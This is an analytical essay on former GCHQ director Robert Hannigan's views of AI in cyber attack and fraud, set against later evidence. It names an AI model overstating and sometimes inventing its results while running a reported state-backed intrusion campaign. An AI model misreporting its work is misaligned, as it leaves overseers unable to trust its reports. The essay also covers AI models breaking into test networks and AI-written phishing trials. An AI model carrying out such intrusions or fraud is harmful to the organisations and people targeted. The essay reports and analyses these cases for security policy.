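# Robert Hannigan on AI in cyber attack and defence

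## Hannigan's career and his early warnings about cyber attack

Robert Hannigan ran GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, from November 2014 to April 2017. During that time the agency set up the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises the country on cyber attack and leads the response to serious incidents. He has since worked in the security industry and, from 2021, as Warden (head) of Wadham College, Oxford. Journalists, conference organisers and parliamentary committees often ask him how dangerous cyber attack is and, in recent years, how artificial intelligence (AI) changes it. His answers on AI are short and scattered, and they build on a view of cyber attack he formed earlier, mostly from the ransomware outbreaks of 2017.

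### Career and commercial interests

Hannigan knows cyber security as a senior official rather than an engineer. He studied classics, and as security adviser to the Prime Minister from 2007 to 2010 he drew up Britain's first cyber security strategy, according to the *About* page of his website. Hannigan (2019) recalls in *Organising a Government for Cyber*, a paper for the defence think tank RUSI, that some 15 departments, agencies and police bodies then each thought they had a key role in cyber security, and that very few of the people involved had deep technical skills. By his account, ministers decided in 2015 to put the main functions into one centre inside GCHQ, the NCSC. It started work in shadow form in 2016, opened officially in February 2017 and handled around 600 major incidents in its first year, more than its founders had expected.

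He has chaired the international business of BlueVoyant, which sells security services, since 2017. Since 2018 he has also chaired the advisory board of LORCA, the London Office for Rapid Cybersecurity Advancement, a government-backed scheme that helps young security companies grow. He advised the insurer Hiscox until 2020 and the consultancy McKinsey until 2021.

So Hannigan has a commercial interest in how seriously companies take the threat, and it sometimes shows. In a November 2018 article listed on his website, he argued that the most cost-effective answer for many companies would be a managed security service, which an outside firm runs for them. He may well be right, but that is close to what BlueVoyant sells. To his credit, he wrote in the RUSI paper that the security industry has had "some self-interest" in treating security as an extra. His alarming statements probably need more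 checking than his reassuring ones, which don't help BlueVoyant sell its services.

### How an attack runs

An attacker can get into a system by deceiving a person, which security specialists call social engineering. The most common form is phishing, a fraudulent email or message that gets someone to open an infected file or type a password into a false website. The attacker can also use a vulnerability, a flaw in software or hardware that lets an outsider get in or do damage. The maker can remove the flaw with a software update called a patch, but this protects only the customers who install it. Hannigan names email and unpatched software as the two main routes. An attacker may also get in through a supplier or product that the target trusts, which is called a supply chain attack. Once inside, the intruder looks for accounts with wider powers and moves from machine to machine towards whatever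 is worth stealing or damaging. The intruder may then steal data, obtain a false payment, wreck equipment or use ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays. The extent of the harm depends a good deal on resilience, the victim's ability to contain the attack and get back to work.

The WannaCry ransomware outbreak of May 2017 shows how much damage one missing update can allow. Hackers had stolen EternalBlue, a US National Security Agency (NSA) tool that exploited a flaw in Windows. Williams (2018) recounts in *Robert Hannigan*, an interview for the New Statesman, that Microsoft issued a patch but thousands of customers, including NHS hospitals, had not installed it in time. WannaCry reached hundreds of thousands of computers in 150 countries and disrupted nearly 20,000 NHS appointments, according to IBTimes UK's *North Korean hackers planning devastating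 UK cyberattacks, ex-GCHQ chief warns*. Two months later NotPetya, which used the same stolen code, shut factories across Europe for weeks. Britain and the United States blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia for NotPetya.

Williams asked Hannigan whether the NSA bore responsibility. "Not really," he said, because a patch existed. He did think agencies should report most of the vulnerabilities they discover but keep some tools for difficult work. As one might expect from a former agency head, he put most of the responsibility on the customers who failed to update.

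### Active Cyber Defence

By 2015 surveys showed that the government's campaign to make companies and individuals more careful had stopped producing much improvement. Hannigan and Ciaran Martin, later the NCSC's first chief executive, asked Ian Levy, a GCHQ technical expert, what he would do for the country's security if he could start from scratch. Levy proposed 12 actions and later refined them into seven strands, which became Active Cyber Defence. The programme removes common attacks from the network before anyone has to make a decision about them. Hannigan concedes that the name, which suggests hacking the hackers back, "was probably not helpful".

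Several of its parts are simple to describe:

- An email standard called DMARC lets the owner of an address such as gov.uk have other mail systems reject messages that falsely claim to come from it.
- A takedown service looks for phishing sites and gets the companies that host them to remove them.
- A filter works on the domain name system, the internet's address book. When a public-sector computer asks for the address of a site known to be harmful, the filter refuses to supply it.
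- Web Check does vulnerability scanning: it automatically checks public-sector websites for flaws that are already known and sends the owner a report.

The remaining strands aim to make British internet traffic harder to divert, warn people whose software is out of date and find replacements for passwords. As Hannigan describes it, all of this is automation, meaning machines carry out fixed steps faster and at larger scale, and none of it depends on AI.

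Levy published results after a year. In 2017 the NCSC removed 18,067 phishing sites that posed as British government sites, and the median time such a site stayed up fell from 42 hours to 10. In one month about 30.3 million forged messages went undelivered. Britain's share of the world's phishing sites fell from 5.5% to 2.9%.

Britain's share of phishing fell partly because phishing grew elsewhere. Worldwide, it grew by an estimated 50% in the same year, so if the two periods match, the number of sites hosted in Britain fell by only about a fifth. The programme's designer compiled the figures, which do not measure money or data saved. Hannigan acknowledges that the wider strategy assumed criminals would move on to easier targets abroad, and that nobody would be able to test this for some time. In September 2018, in evidence printed in the Select Committee on International Relations' *UK foreign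 policy in changed world conditions* (2018), he still called Active Cyber Defence an experiment that would stop "a lot of the rubbish" but not every attack. He defended the principle by comparing it to cars, where nobody expects a driver to decide how many airbags to fit.

### Where he has set out his views

The RUSI paper is his most substantial piece of writing on cyber security policy. He also co-wrote a 2020 review of security for connected industrial equipment, and RUSI's profile, *Robert Hannigan CMG*, lists a 2024 book on problem-solving and creativity in the secret world. Two parliamentary committees questioned him in 2018, and the transcripts are useful because they give his words in full and members could press him. The rest of the record is newspaper columns, talks and interviews, and some of the talks survive mainly as quotations chosen by a reporter.

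Hannigan's known columns in the Financial Times are about subjects other than AI. The first, in November 2014, attacked American technology companies over terrorists' use of their services, and he returned to extremism and Silicon Valley in June 2017. In March 2017 he wrote that company directors still saw cyber security as "a baffling problem for IT experts to fix", a line that Board Agenda quoted. In July 2018 he wrote about the security risk in China's growing lead in technology, and in February 2019 about Huawei, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer. Morris (2019), in *UK cyber intelligence expert condemns "hysteria" over Chinese tech*, reports that he opposed a blanket ban and wanted technical experts to judge the risk. He has also written in the Financial Times about criminal groups and North Korea.

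None of these columns, and none of those listed on his website for 2018 to 2020, deals with attackers' use of AI. He gave his views on the subject in talks and interviews, chiefly a keynote for LORCA (reported in ITPro's *AI is too risky for hackers, says former GCHQ boss*), an Oxford interview in 2023, and conversations in 2025 such as The Cipher Brief's *Former GCHQ Chief*.

### Ransomware, miscalculation and tools for sale

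At a Financial Times summit in late 2017, Hannigan predicted more ransomware and attacks on a greater scale. IBTimes UK reported that he pointed to WannaCry, which he called a reasonably sophisticated tool "used rather ineptly". He argued that North Korea could not have wanted to hit the NHS, because it was never going to pay a ransom. He thought that the people behind the attack would learn and that better tools were already in circulation.

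Hannigan gave a mechanism for his prediction, which many such warnings lack. IBTimes UK reported it as a warning about the next year, so it also had a rough time frame. But it included no numbers, and predictions of "more" and "greater" are hard to get wrong in a growing field. Hannigan acknowledged the difficulty of putting numbers on cyber threats in the RUSI paper, where he wrote that the figures are always large, "because all figures on the internet are", and that no one knows the total.

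His second worry was accident, which he set out in evidence to Parliament on 29 January 2018, printed in the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy's *National Security Capability Review* (2018). Governments have tested nuclear weapons and know what they do, but they have not tested cyber weapons in that way, and malicious software can spread far beyond its target. His main example was NotPetya. He thought the damage to European manufacturers was a side effect of a political operation. He told Williams that he could not believe Russia had intended it, and that the important point was that "they didn't care". In June 2018, at the Infosecurity Europe conference in London, he said that "the risk of miscalculation is huge", according to The Register's *Russia appears to be 'live testing' cyber attacks*. Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Chief Urges Action as AI Reshapes Cyber Threats*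 reports that in May 2026 Anne Keast-Butler, one of his successors as director of GCHQ, said the risk of miscalculation was as high as she had seen in three decades. She seems to have meant national security in general.

At the January hearing, Hannigan told the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy that nobody had yet died through a cyber attack, but he thought it "just a matter of time" if people took reckless gambles inside power grids or hospitals. In a 2022 interview with CTC Sentinel, the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, he described what he called the first cyber homicide he could think of. Ransomware had paralysed a German hospital in 2020, an ambulance had to take a woman elsewhere, and she died on the way. The case fits his prediction in that nobody seems to have planned her death. It is weaker as proof that a cyber attack had killed someone,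 because the German police had opened a homicide inquiry, which does not establish the cause of her death.

In the same interview he said that attackers could now buy the technology "as a service or commodity". At Infosecurity Europe in 2018 he had already described a marketplace in which criminals made up for their shortage of skills by hiring one another, much as in a gig economy. If tools are for sale, people can attack without being able to write them. Some of the best tools in criminal hands began as government property, and some governments use criminal groups as proxies. Hannigan told the Select Committee on International Relations that in Russia the same person might work for the state by day and for a gang at night, at the same computer.

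### "State cyber threats do get overplayed"

That phrase comes from a June 2023 University of Oxford interview, *From Wadham to GCHQ and back*. Hannigan gave several reasons why Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 did not bring the crippling cyber attack that many commentators had expected. Russia had already carried out a barrage of cyber attacks before the invasion, it expected a quick victory and wanted to use Ukraine's telephone networks itself, and destructive software can also harm whoever releases it. He added that Ukraine had defended itself well with outside help. He said that states overestimate their cyber capabilities much as they overestimate their armies, and that cyber attacks are most useful in the run-up to a conflict.

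He was explaining the outcome with more than a year of hindsight, but he had expressed similar caution before. In 2022 he told CTC Sentinel that attackers can cause a great deal of disruption but find it "quite difficult" to cause lasting destruction. He worried much less about cyber terrorism than about chemical, biological or nuclear terrorism. In January 2018 he had already told Parliament that most attacks are ordinary crime, and that crime was the bigger threat even if hostile states were the more potent one.

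Hannigan's view that deaths from cyber attack were almost inevitable is mostly consistent with his view that the threat is exaggerated. He fears careless people with powerful tools and a very large volume of theft and extortion aimed at badly defended organisations, but he doubts that a government can reliably bring down a country on purpose. His tone did shift, however. Asked in June 2018 whether Britain was at cyberwar with Russia, he replied that it probably was, according to The Register. It is hard to imagine him answering so readily in 2023.

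### First remarks on AI

Hannigan mentions AI only briefly in the parliamentary evidence and the RUSI paper, and does not explain in either how an attacker would use it. In the paper he lists it among "vague and fashionable buzzwords", beside blockchain and quantum computing. A paragraph later he writes that fast processing, partly through AI, will inevitably turn humans into "bystanders rather than decision-makers in many areas", and asks how anyone will know which algorithms to trust. He also expects China to lead in parts of the field, which would make it harder for Western states to vouch for the technology they buy. He spoke to the Lords committee in September 2018 about AI in government decisions and the need to convince the public that its use was ethical.

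At a January 2018 hearing of the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy, Lord Harris of Haringey asked who in government was responsible for AI as a threat to the country. Hannigan said that AI "is not an incoming threat" in itself but might strengthen other threats. He thought it better to look at each of those separately than to make the intelligence agencies responsible for AI as a whole. He also said that attackers were increasingly using AI, including in cyber attacks, but gave no example. ITPro reported that he said in a later keynote for LORCA that there was very little evidence of AI in cyber crime or terrorism.

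## Whether attackers use AI to break into systems

In his keynote at LORCA Live, his fullest public statement on attackers' use of AI, Hannigan told an audience from the security industry that most of the stories about AI hackers were wrong. Seven Hills' *LORCA Live cyber conference returns for 2021 edition* describes the event as a three-day virtual conference in March 2021. The exact day of the talk is uncertain, but Horton (2021) had quoted it at length in *Government calls for greater efforts to fight cybercrime* by 30 March.

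### "Why would you bother?"

Hannigan defined AI as "machines that act intelligently on data", according to Infosecurity Magazine, and distinguished it from automation, which only does things faster, more efficiently and at greater scale. He said criminals were using automated tools on a large scale, for example to scan for vulnerabilities, but these "are not what I would call AI". He had read "lots and lots of scare stories" about criminals and terrorists using AI but had seen "virtually no evidence" for them, with a couple of exceptions. The exception he described was social engineering, which he counted as fraud.

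Hannigan also questioned whether attackers have an incentive to use AI. Why would a criminal group "invest in and take trouble over AI", he asked, "when you don't need to?" He thought AI could even be a handicap for more careful attackers, and cited SolarWinds, an American company whose software manages computer networks. In 2020 intruders hid malicious code in a SolarWinds update, which about 18,000 customers installed. The White House said in February 2021 that the intruders then compromised nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. Hannigan thought this supply chain attack looked "hand-curated", as ITPro put it, because the attackers wanted to hide, and using AI to do the same thing at scale would probably have exposed them.

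Hannigan did not rule AI out, saying it "probably will come as part of this arms race". ITPro paraphrased this as a forecast for the near future, but in that remark he did not say when.

### How well the argument held in 2021

Hannigan's phrase "virtually no evidence" was probably fair as a report of what he had seen. In March 2021 a criminal could not yet rent a model that wrote working programs on request. But three years earlier he had told a parliamentary committee that attackers were increasingly using AI, including in cyber attacks. He does not seem to have explained whether he had changed his mind or tightened his definition.

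Hannigan's definition excluded speed and scale from the start, so evidence that attacks were getting faster or more numerous could not count against him. He was right that the industry called a lot of ordinary software AI. But the difference may not matter to victims, since WannaCry did its damage without AI.

Hannigan's reading of SolarWinds fits the numbers, because the intruders went further with fewer than 1% of the customers who had installed the update. But this is only one case, and the intruders were unusually patient. Spies lose their access when someone notices them, whereas a ransomware gang has to announce itself to get paid, so the risk of exposure should deter it much less.

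The step about investment is the weakest. It assumes that a gang would have to develop AI itself, which does not fit the criminal market in skills and tools that Hannigan described in 2018 and 2022. In such a market, somebody else was always likely to pay for the AI, and criminals would rent, steal or download it.

Hannigan's general claim did not hold for long. In January 2024 the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat* judged that every type of attacker, skilled or not, was already using AI "to varying degrees". But it said the gains were in reconnaissance and social engineering, and Hannigan had made an exception for social engineering.

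### Scanning for known flaws and discovering new ones

Hannigan had good reason to describe vulnerability scanning as automation. A scanner compares what a machine is running with a list of flaws that people have already found and the product versions that contain them, as Web Check does for British public-sector sites. It can check an enormous number of machines, but it cannot report a flaw that nobody has put on the list.

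To find an unknown vulnerability, a researcher reads a program, works out what the programmer assumed, thinks of a case where that assumption fails, and tests it. Most of these ideas are wrong, but each failure suggests what to try next. A successful search finds a flaw that the maker doesn't know about, called a zero-day. No patch exists for it, so a customer who has installed every update is still exposed. Hannigan's answer to who was to blame for WannaCry was that a patch was available, but that answer doesn't help such a customer.

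Machines helped find software flaws long before 2021. For decades programmers have run tools that feed random input to software and record what makes it crash. These tools follow fixed steps and have found many new flaws, but people still had to work out what a crash meant. Aybars Tuncdogan writes in RUSI's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence* that finding, confirming and exploiting a zero-day often took specialists months or years, and that the code to exploit one in a web browser can sell for between a few hundred thousand and several million dollars.

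Hannigan's distinction does not hold for a model that does this work itself. Such a model acts intelligently on data, in any ordinary sense of his phrase, because it produces knowledge that nobody gave it. It also works faster, more cheaply and at greater scale than people can. In the talk he used intelligence and scale to tell AI from automation, and automated discovery has both.

Tuncdogan is calmer about the consequences than this might suggest. He points out that easy-to-use hacking tools caused similar alarm in the 2000s, but attackers and defenders both adopted them and human skill still mattered. He expects the same to happen with AI after a dangerous period of adjustment. He may be right, but his forecast is about who benefits in the end, and he accepts that attackers will use AI.

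### Claude Mythos and the British tests

The American AI company Anthropic disclosed in April 2026 that its model Claude Mythos had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026) reports that only about 40 organisations, mostly American, had access to the model by May. Tuncdogan says it helped find 271 flaws in Firefox, where an earlier Anthropic model had found 22. The severity of the 271 flaws is undisclosed, so the comparison may exaggerate the increase in flaws that an attacker could use.

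Finding a flaw is only part of an attack. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tests the rest by having models try to break into simulated company networks. In April, Mythos became the first model to get all the way through an earlier, weakly defended network, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy, the hardest network so far, took five months to build and has stronger controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's results, published on 1 December 2026, show that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra got through it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

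GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its networks before. This seems to go beyond carrying out fixed steps faster.

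These are still laboratory results. AISI had switched off the safeguards meant to stop public users from doing this. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) lists further limits: the network had no security team watching it, no real users and no cloud systems, and a configuration mistake gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI intended. The NCSC warned against reading the test as proof that AI can reliably defeat any well-defended organisation. It also thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the latest models could break into some British company networks, and it expects freely downloadable models to have similar abilities during 2027.

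Hannigan has made no known public comment on Mythos or any similar model as of early December 2026, so it is unclear whether he would still draw the line where he did in 2021.

### Attacks on real organisations

The first well-documented intrusion campaign run mostly by AI came before Mythos. Anthropic's November 2025 report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, described a group that Anthropic believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had used Anthropic's Claude model against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. Claude also overstated its results and sometimes invented them, so people had to check them.

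This case counts against Hannigan's SolarWinds argument, because a state group did go to the trouble of using AI. He was partly right about the risk, since Anthropic noticed the activity on its own service, investigated and closed the accounts. Attackers who use a commercial model can be observed by the company that runs it, a danger that did not exist in the same form in 2021. They can avoid that danger by downloading an open model and running it privately.

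By the autumn of 2026, attackers were using AI to break into systems. On 24 November the NCSC said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks across several sectors since September. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that attackers were combining hacking software originally designed for security testing with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. An analyst at the security firm CrowdStrike told a conference that month that it was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents. In one attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker gave only rudimentary instructions and the agent found a way in within 90 minutes.

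That answers "why would you bother" fairly directly, since it now takes very little effort. But much of the same NCSC post supports Hannigan. None of the weaknesses was new, and ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly all the attacks. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, adds that the activity is noisy and therefore easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that future tools might be stealthier. Hannigan was right that using AI at scale risks exposing the attacker, but many attackers evidently don't mind.

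The size of the increase is hard to determine. Kobie (2026) reports in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* that Reuters surveyed 16 security companies and found breaches up by 30% to 100%, with some firms turning clients away. The sample is small, and these companies benefit from alarm. Hannigan had called their industry "great at scare stories". Kobie also reports that the British prime minister said attackers had used AI against the Department for Work and Pensions in November. That claim is more specific and comes from someone with less commercial interest in the threat.

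The evidence on terrorists is thinner. Khanna (2026) reports in *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* that the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said in October 2026 that terrorists were already exploiting AI for "attack capabilities". That phrase could cover planning a bombing or breaking into a computer. The statement counts against Hannigan's general remark about terrorists using AI, but it doesn't establish that they use it for hacking.

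### More flaws, but no new kinds of attack

Richard Horne, who runs the NCSC, has been the most prominent defender of a position like Hannigan's. In April 2026, about two weeks after the Mythos announcement, he said that the new models were "not finding new attacks, they're just exposing more security vulnerabilities". Manthorpe (2026) reports in *UK's top cybersecurity chief warns against AI threats* that Horne did not consider AI a national security threat at that point. Hannigan had told Parliament much the same in 2018.

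Horne's point is sound if it is about kinds of attack. Most flaws that models find belong to familiar types, and an intruder who gets in through one then does what intruders have always done. But a flaw of a familiar type can still be new to everyone who has to defend against it. Horne knows this, and in the same interview he called for "10 times urgency" and said the time available for critical patches was shrinking from days to minutes.

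Horne and Hannigan describe the change in similar words but draw opposite conclusions. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to increase the "speed, scale and efficiency" of hostile operations while leaving attackers' goals much the same. Horne treats these qualities as the danger, whereas Hannigan used almost the same ones in 2021 to explain what automation is and why people should worry less.

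Reports on exploitation seem at first to support the calmer view. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that software makers issued patches at record rates over the summer of 2026, but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in cyber attacks by late September. The number of newly found flaws is therefore a poor measure of how many attacks to expect.

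However, the number of flaws attackers use can grow even if it remains a small share of all known flaws. If attackers used one flaw in every hundred and the number of known flaws doubled from 10,000 to 20,000, the number in use would double too, from 100 to 200. Counting flaws would also miss the increase in attacks if a gang used one old flaw against a thousand companies instead of ten. The NCSC described roughly this pattern in November.

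On 3 November, Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that experts had seen no rise in exploitation to match the surge in discoveries. Three weeks later, the NCSC said the marked rise in attacks had begun in September. Both can be true if attacks rose much less than discoveries did, and victims also take time to notice and report attacks.

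As evidence that the concern is real, CMS cites a finding by the telecoms company Verizon that 31% of breaches began with an exploited vulnerability, the first time in 19 years that this had overtaken stolen passwords and other credentials. But Verizon published the finding on 19 May 2026, only weeks after Anthropic disclosed what Mythos could do, so nearly all of those breaches must have happened before that disclosure. They show that unpatched software was already the weak point, which Hannigan had been saying since 2017.

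### Finding against fixing

Finding a flaw protects nobody until somebody repairs it. Anthropic shares Mythos with selected organisations through Project Glasswing so that they can repair software before attackers find the same flaws. In late October 2026, governments and companies were working on urgent updates after AI helped to find two critical flaws in a programming language that 70% of the world's websites rely on, according to ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026). In theory, the flaws could let an attacker take control of a web server without a password.

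Fixing a flaw can take longer than finding it because it involves more people. A maintainer must confirm the report, write a patch that doesn't break anything else and release it, and then every customer must install it. WannaCry spread because so many customers had not installed the patch. Rushed patching can also cause problems, and Johnson notes that in November American policymakers were looking at outages that seemed to come partly from the mass patching of AI-found flaws.

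An unfixed flaw does no harm until an attacker learns of it. Tuncdogan cites research by RAND, an American policy institute, that zero-day exploits used to remain useful for an average of 6.9 years after being privately discovered. Flaws presumably stayed hidden that long because few people had the skill and patience to look for them. If a cheap AI model can look for them instead, the people who have to fix them probably have much less time.

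Some organisations are fixing flaws much faster than before. Horne said in November that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand in one month. Well-staffed organisations seem able to fix flaws at roughly the new pace. Smaller projects are more likely to have trouble, as are customers running old equipment that no longer gets patches.

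### The warning about critical infrastructure

Horne's most serious forecast concerns power stations, water works and factories, where old equipment is common. ABC News reports that he said on 3 November 2026 that Britain would probably face AI cyber attacks on its critical infrastructure by 2028. He pointed to recent attacks on refrigeration in French supermarkets. Britain and EU states have also blamed Russia's FSB security service for an attack on Poland's electricity grid in December 2025, which could have cut off power to 500,000 people if it had succeeded.

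Neither example, as ABC News describes it, depended on AI. They show that attackers are willing to go after such systems, and the forecast is that AI will make it easier for more of them to try. But according to the annual report Horne was launching, hostile states and criminals would use AI mainly to extend existing techniques, and less to find new flaws. Even an attack that did little damage would fulfil Horne's prediction, so it is a weaker claim than the headlines suggest. Horne did give a date, unlike Hannigan when he said that AI would probably come to attackers.

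## AI-assisted fraud, phishing and the loss of trust

Hannigan told the LORCA audience in 2021 that he saw almost no sign of attackers using AI, except in social engineering. He said criminals were already using it to run social media accounts at scale and to make deepfakes, which are synthetic recordings or images that imitate a real person. "But that's really about AI-enabled fraud," he added, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

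Hannigan's remark separates deceiving people from breaking into computers, but break-ins often start with a phishing email. By treating social engineering as fraud, he probably made AI's role in cyber attack look smaller than it was.

### From fraud to "the credibility of everything"

By June 2023 the exception had become his main worry about AI. "You don't know if what you're looking at is real," he told the University of Oxford, and he warned that trust could be "undermined on an industrial scale". He said that talk of killer robots distracted from this more urgent threat. He called the record of technology regulation "awful" and said that regulators and politicians lacked the skills to understand what they were regulating. He also complained that technology companies, for commercial reasons, hold back data that would help security.

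In terms of technique, this extends what he said in 2021, since a cloned voice that persuades an accountant can also persuade a voter. But the harm he describes is different. Fraud needs a victim who believes something false, whereas a general loss of trust also hurts people who are never fooled, because they start to doubt things that are true and may ignore a genuine warning from their bank.

His view of how much this matters changed more clearly. In 2021 he told a security audience to calm down, and in 2023 he said that AI brought "a whole new level of threat". The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 may explain much of the change. He also said he was worried about what AI would mean for the security of networks, which is harder to reconcile with the earlier talk, but he didn't say how AI would threaten them.

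Hannigan's remark about killer robots is the least developed. He assumed that attention to one danger comes at the expense of another, which is possible, but he offered no evidence for it and did not say which rules he wanted. His complaint about skills is at least based on some experience, since he had watched departments with very little technical knowledge compete to run Britain's cyber security.

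### What changes for the fraudster

Generative AI, meaning models that produce text, sound and images, helps with several parts of a fraud. *Digital deception* (Schmitt and Flechais, 2024) groups the effects under realistic content, better targeting and automated infrastructure. A gang can write fluently in a language none of its members speaks, so clumsy grammar no longer gives the fraud away. It can use a model to read what is online about each target and mention that person's job or current project. It can also imitate someone the target knows. About ten seconds of audio is enough to clone a voice convincingly, according to *Week 31* (2026), a bulletin from Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), and the fake caller can hold a conversation in real time.

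AI also makes all of this cheaper, which can make fraud profitable even if the messages are no more convincing than before. Suppose one personalised email in 1,000 leads to a successful fraud, and each fraud brings in $2,000. If a person needs seven minutes to research and write each email, and the gang values that time at $30 an hour, each email costs $3.50. A thousand emails then cost $3,500 and bring in $2,000, so the gang loses $1,500. If a model writes the emails for $0.03 each and fools as many people, a thousand emails cost $30 and the gang makes $1,970.

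On the same numbers, the gang has to take at least $3,500 from each victim to break even with a human writer, but only $30 with the model, so people with very little money become worthwhile targets. The gang would still make a small profit if the model were 60 times less persuasive than the human writer.

The example leaves out keeping the victim talking after the first reply and then moving the money, which may be most of the work. Success rates might also fall as people get used to such emails. Still, for this kind of crime, the example answers Hannigan's 2021 question of why a criminal group would bother with AI. Much like Hannigan, the Swiss centre reasons that scammers will adopt a technique only once it is profitable. It thinks live video deepfakes still take too much manual work and computing for mass use.

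### A trial on 7,741 university staff

The seven minutes and the three cents come from a field experiment by Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*. They sent mock phishing emails to 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its regular security training. For 4,010 of them, a web search for the email address found public information. Small open models, running on the researchers' own hardware, read the first five results, wrote a profile, chose a plausible sender and composed a message. For comparison, a senior researcher wrote 100 personalised emails by hand from the same kind of material, and other staff all got the same generic email.

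| Type of email | People | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised by AI | 3,310 | 10.0% |
| Personalised by an expert | 100 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by AI | 2,165 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a person | 2,166 | 4.1% |

(The 10.0% is a share of emails sent and the other rates are shares of emails delivered. As a share of emails delivered it would be 10.4%.)

AI made no difference to generic phishing, and the expert easily beat it at personalised phishing. The models did add volume, producing 4,010 personalised emails in about 50 hours for roughly $120, whereas the expert needed nearly 12 hours for 100.

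Czybik and colleagues say that AI personalisation almost triples the click rate, but this is probably an overestimate. Only people with information online could receive a personalised email, while most of those who received a generic one had none, and the two groups may behave differently. The researchers also sent generic emails to about 600 people who did have information online. Between 5.6% and 7.6% of them clicked on the AI-written version, depending on how much information there was. Personalisation raised clicks by about half compared with that group, and roughly doubled them compared with the generic email written by a person. The subgroups had only about 100 people each, so these figures are rough.

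Only 6.3% of the people with the most information online clicked on a personalised email, compared with more than 12% of the others. When given a long profile, the models tended to paraphrase it and lose the specific details that make a message convincing.

Real attacks could succeed more or less often than this. The university had warned its staff that a phishing exercise was coming, and the researchers avoided the stronger commercial models. But they had also arranged for the spam filter to let every email through. That may not have mattered much, because the filter flagged one email in 3,949 when they tested it separately. The trial also did not measure how many of the people who clicked would have gone on to type in a password.

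An earlier trial had found no gap between AI and experts. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), who first released their results in late 2024, tested 101 people for *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*. Fully automated emails and emails by human experts each got clicks from 54% of recipients, compared with 12% for a control email. The trial used leading models of the time, which may explain part of the difference in results. But each group had only about 25 people, so one extra click moves a rate by four percentage points, and the tie between AI and experts is not very informative.

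Neither trial measures how often criminals do this. Expert Insights' *AI-Generated Phishing Surges As Attackers Shift Tactics, Hoxhunt Finds* (2026) reports that AI-written messages made up less than 5% of the phishing that the security company Hoxhunt observed for most of 2025, then rose 14-fold late in the year. Hoxhunt sells phishing training, and one or two large campaigns could have caused such a sudden jump.

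### Counting the losses

The best official figures come from the FBI, which began counting AI-related complaints separately in 2025. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of the $20.9 billion in total reported losses. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses. These scams often use fake videos of celebrities or executives, and chatbots that can keep thousands of different conversations going.

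Deepfakes that imitate the boss get the most attention but account for much less. Companies reported $3.05 billion in losses to business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as an executive or supplier to obtain a payment, and linked only $30 million of those losses to AI. Victims of "distress" scams, in which the caller mimics a relative in trouble, reported losing just over $5 million.

These numbers depend on the victim noticing AI and mentioning it. The FBI thinks many victims don't realise it was involved, so the true total is probably higher. Victims can also report AI when none was used. The Swiss centre regularly hears from people who are convinced they heard their own child on the phone, but it cannot tell whether the caller had cloned the voice or a frightened parent only thought they recognised it.

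Only 16 of the complaints that mentioned AI concerned ransomware, and those victims reported no losses. This seems to support Hannigan's view in 2021 that criminals used AI for fraud and little else, but the complaints may undercount AI use in ransomware. Ransomware victims usually don't know what tools the intruder used, whereas fraud victims talk to the fake person.

British figures are even less informative about AI. Payment Expert (2026) reports that confirmed fraud cases rose 11% in 2025 to a record 4.06 million. Losses to authorised push payment fraud, in which criminals trick people into sending the money themselves, rose 19% to £576.4 million. UK Finance (2026), the banks' trade body, says that criminals are using AI to "industrialise operations", but the loss figures do not separate out AI-assisted fraud. The banks also want technology companies to share responsibility for fraud,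 so they have a reason to stress the role of AI. They also call for more data sharing, which is close to what Hannigan asked for in 2023.

A single fraud can involve very large sums. In September 2026, Reuters' *AI Messaging Scam Costs Italy's Top Bank Intesa Millions, Sources Say* described a fraud at Fideuram, the private bank of Intesa Sanpaolo. The chairman believed a request was genuine and told his finance department to arrange several transfers to foreign accounts. The criminals used a cloned voice and a fake WhatsApp message to move €95 million, according to TechSpot's *Scammers used an AI voice clone and a fake WhatsApp message*. The account rests on unnamed sources.

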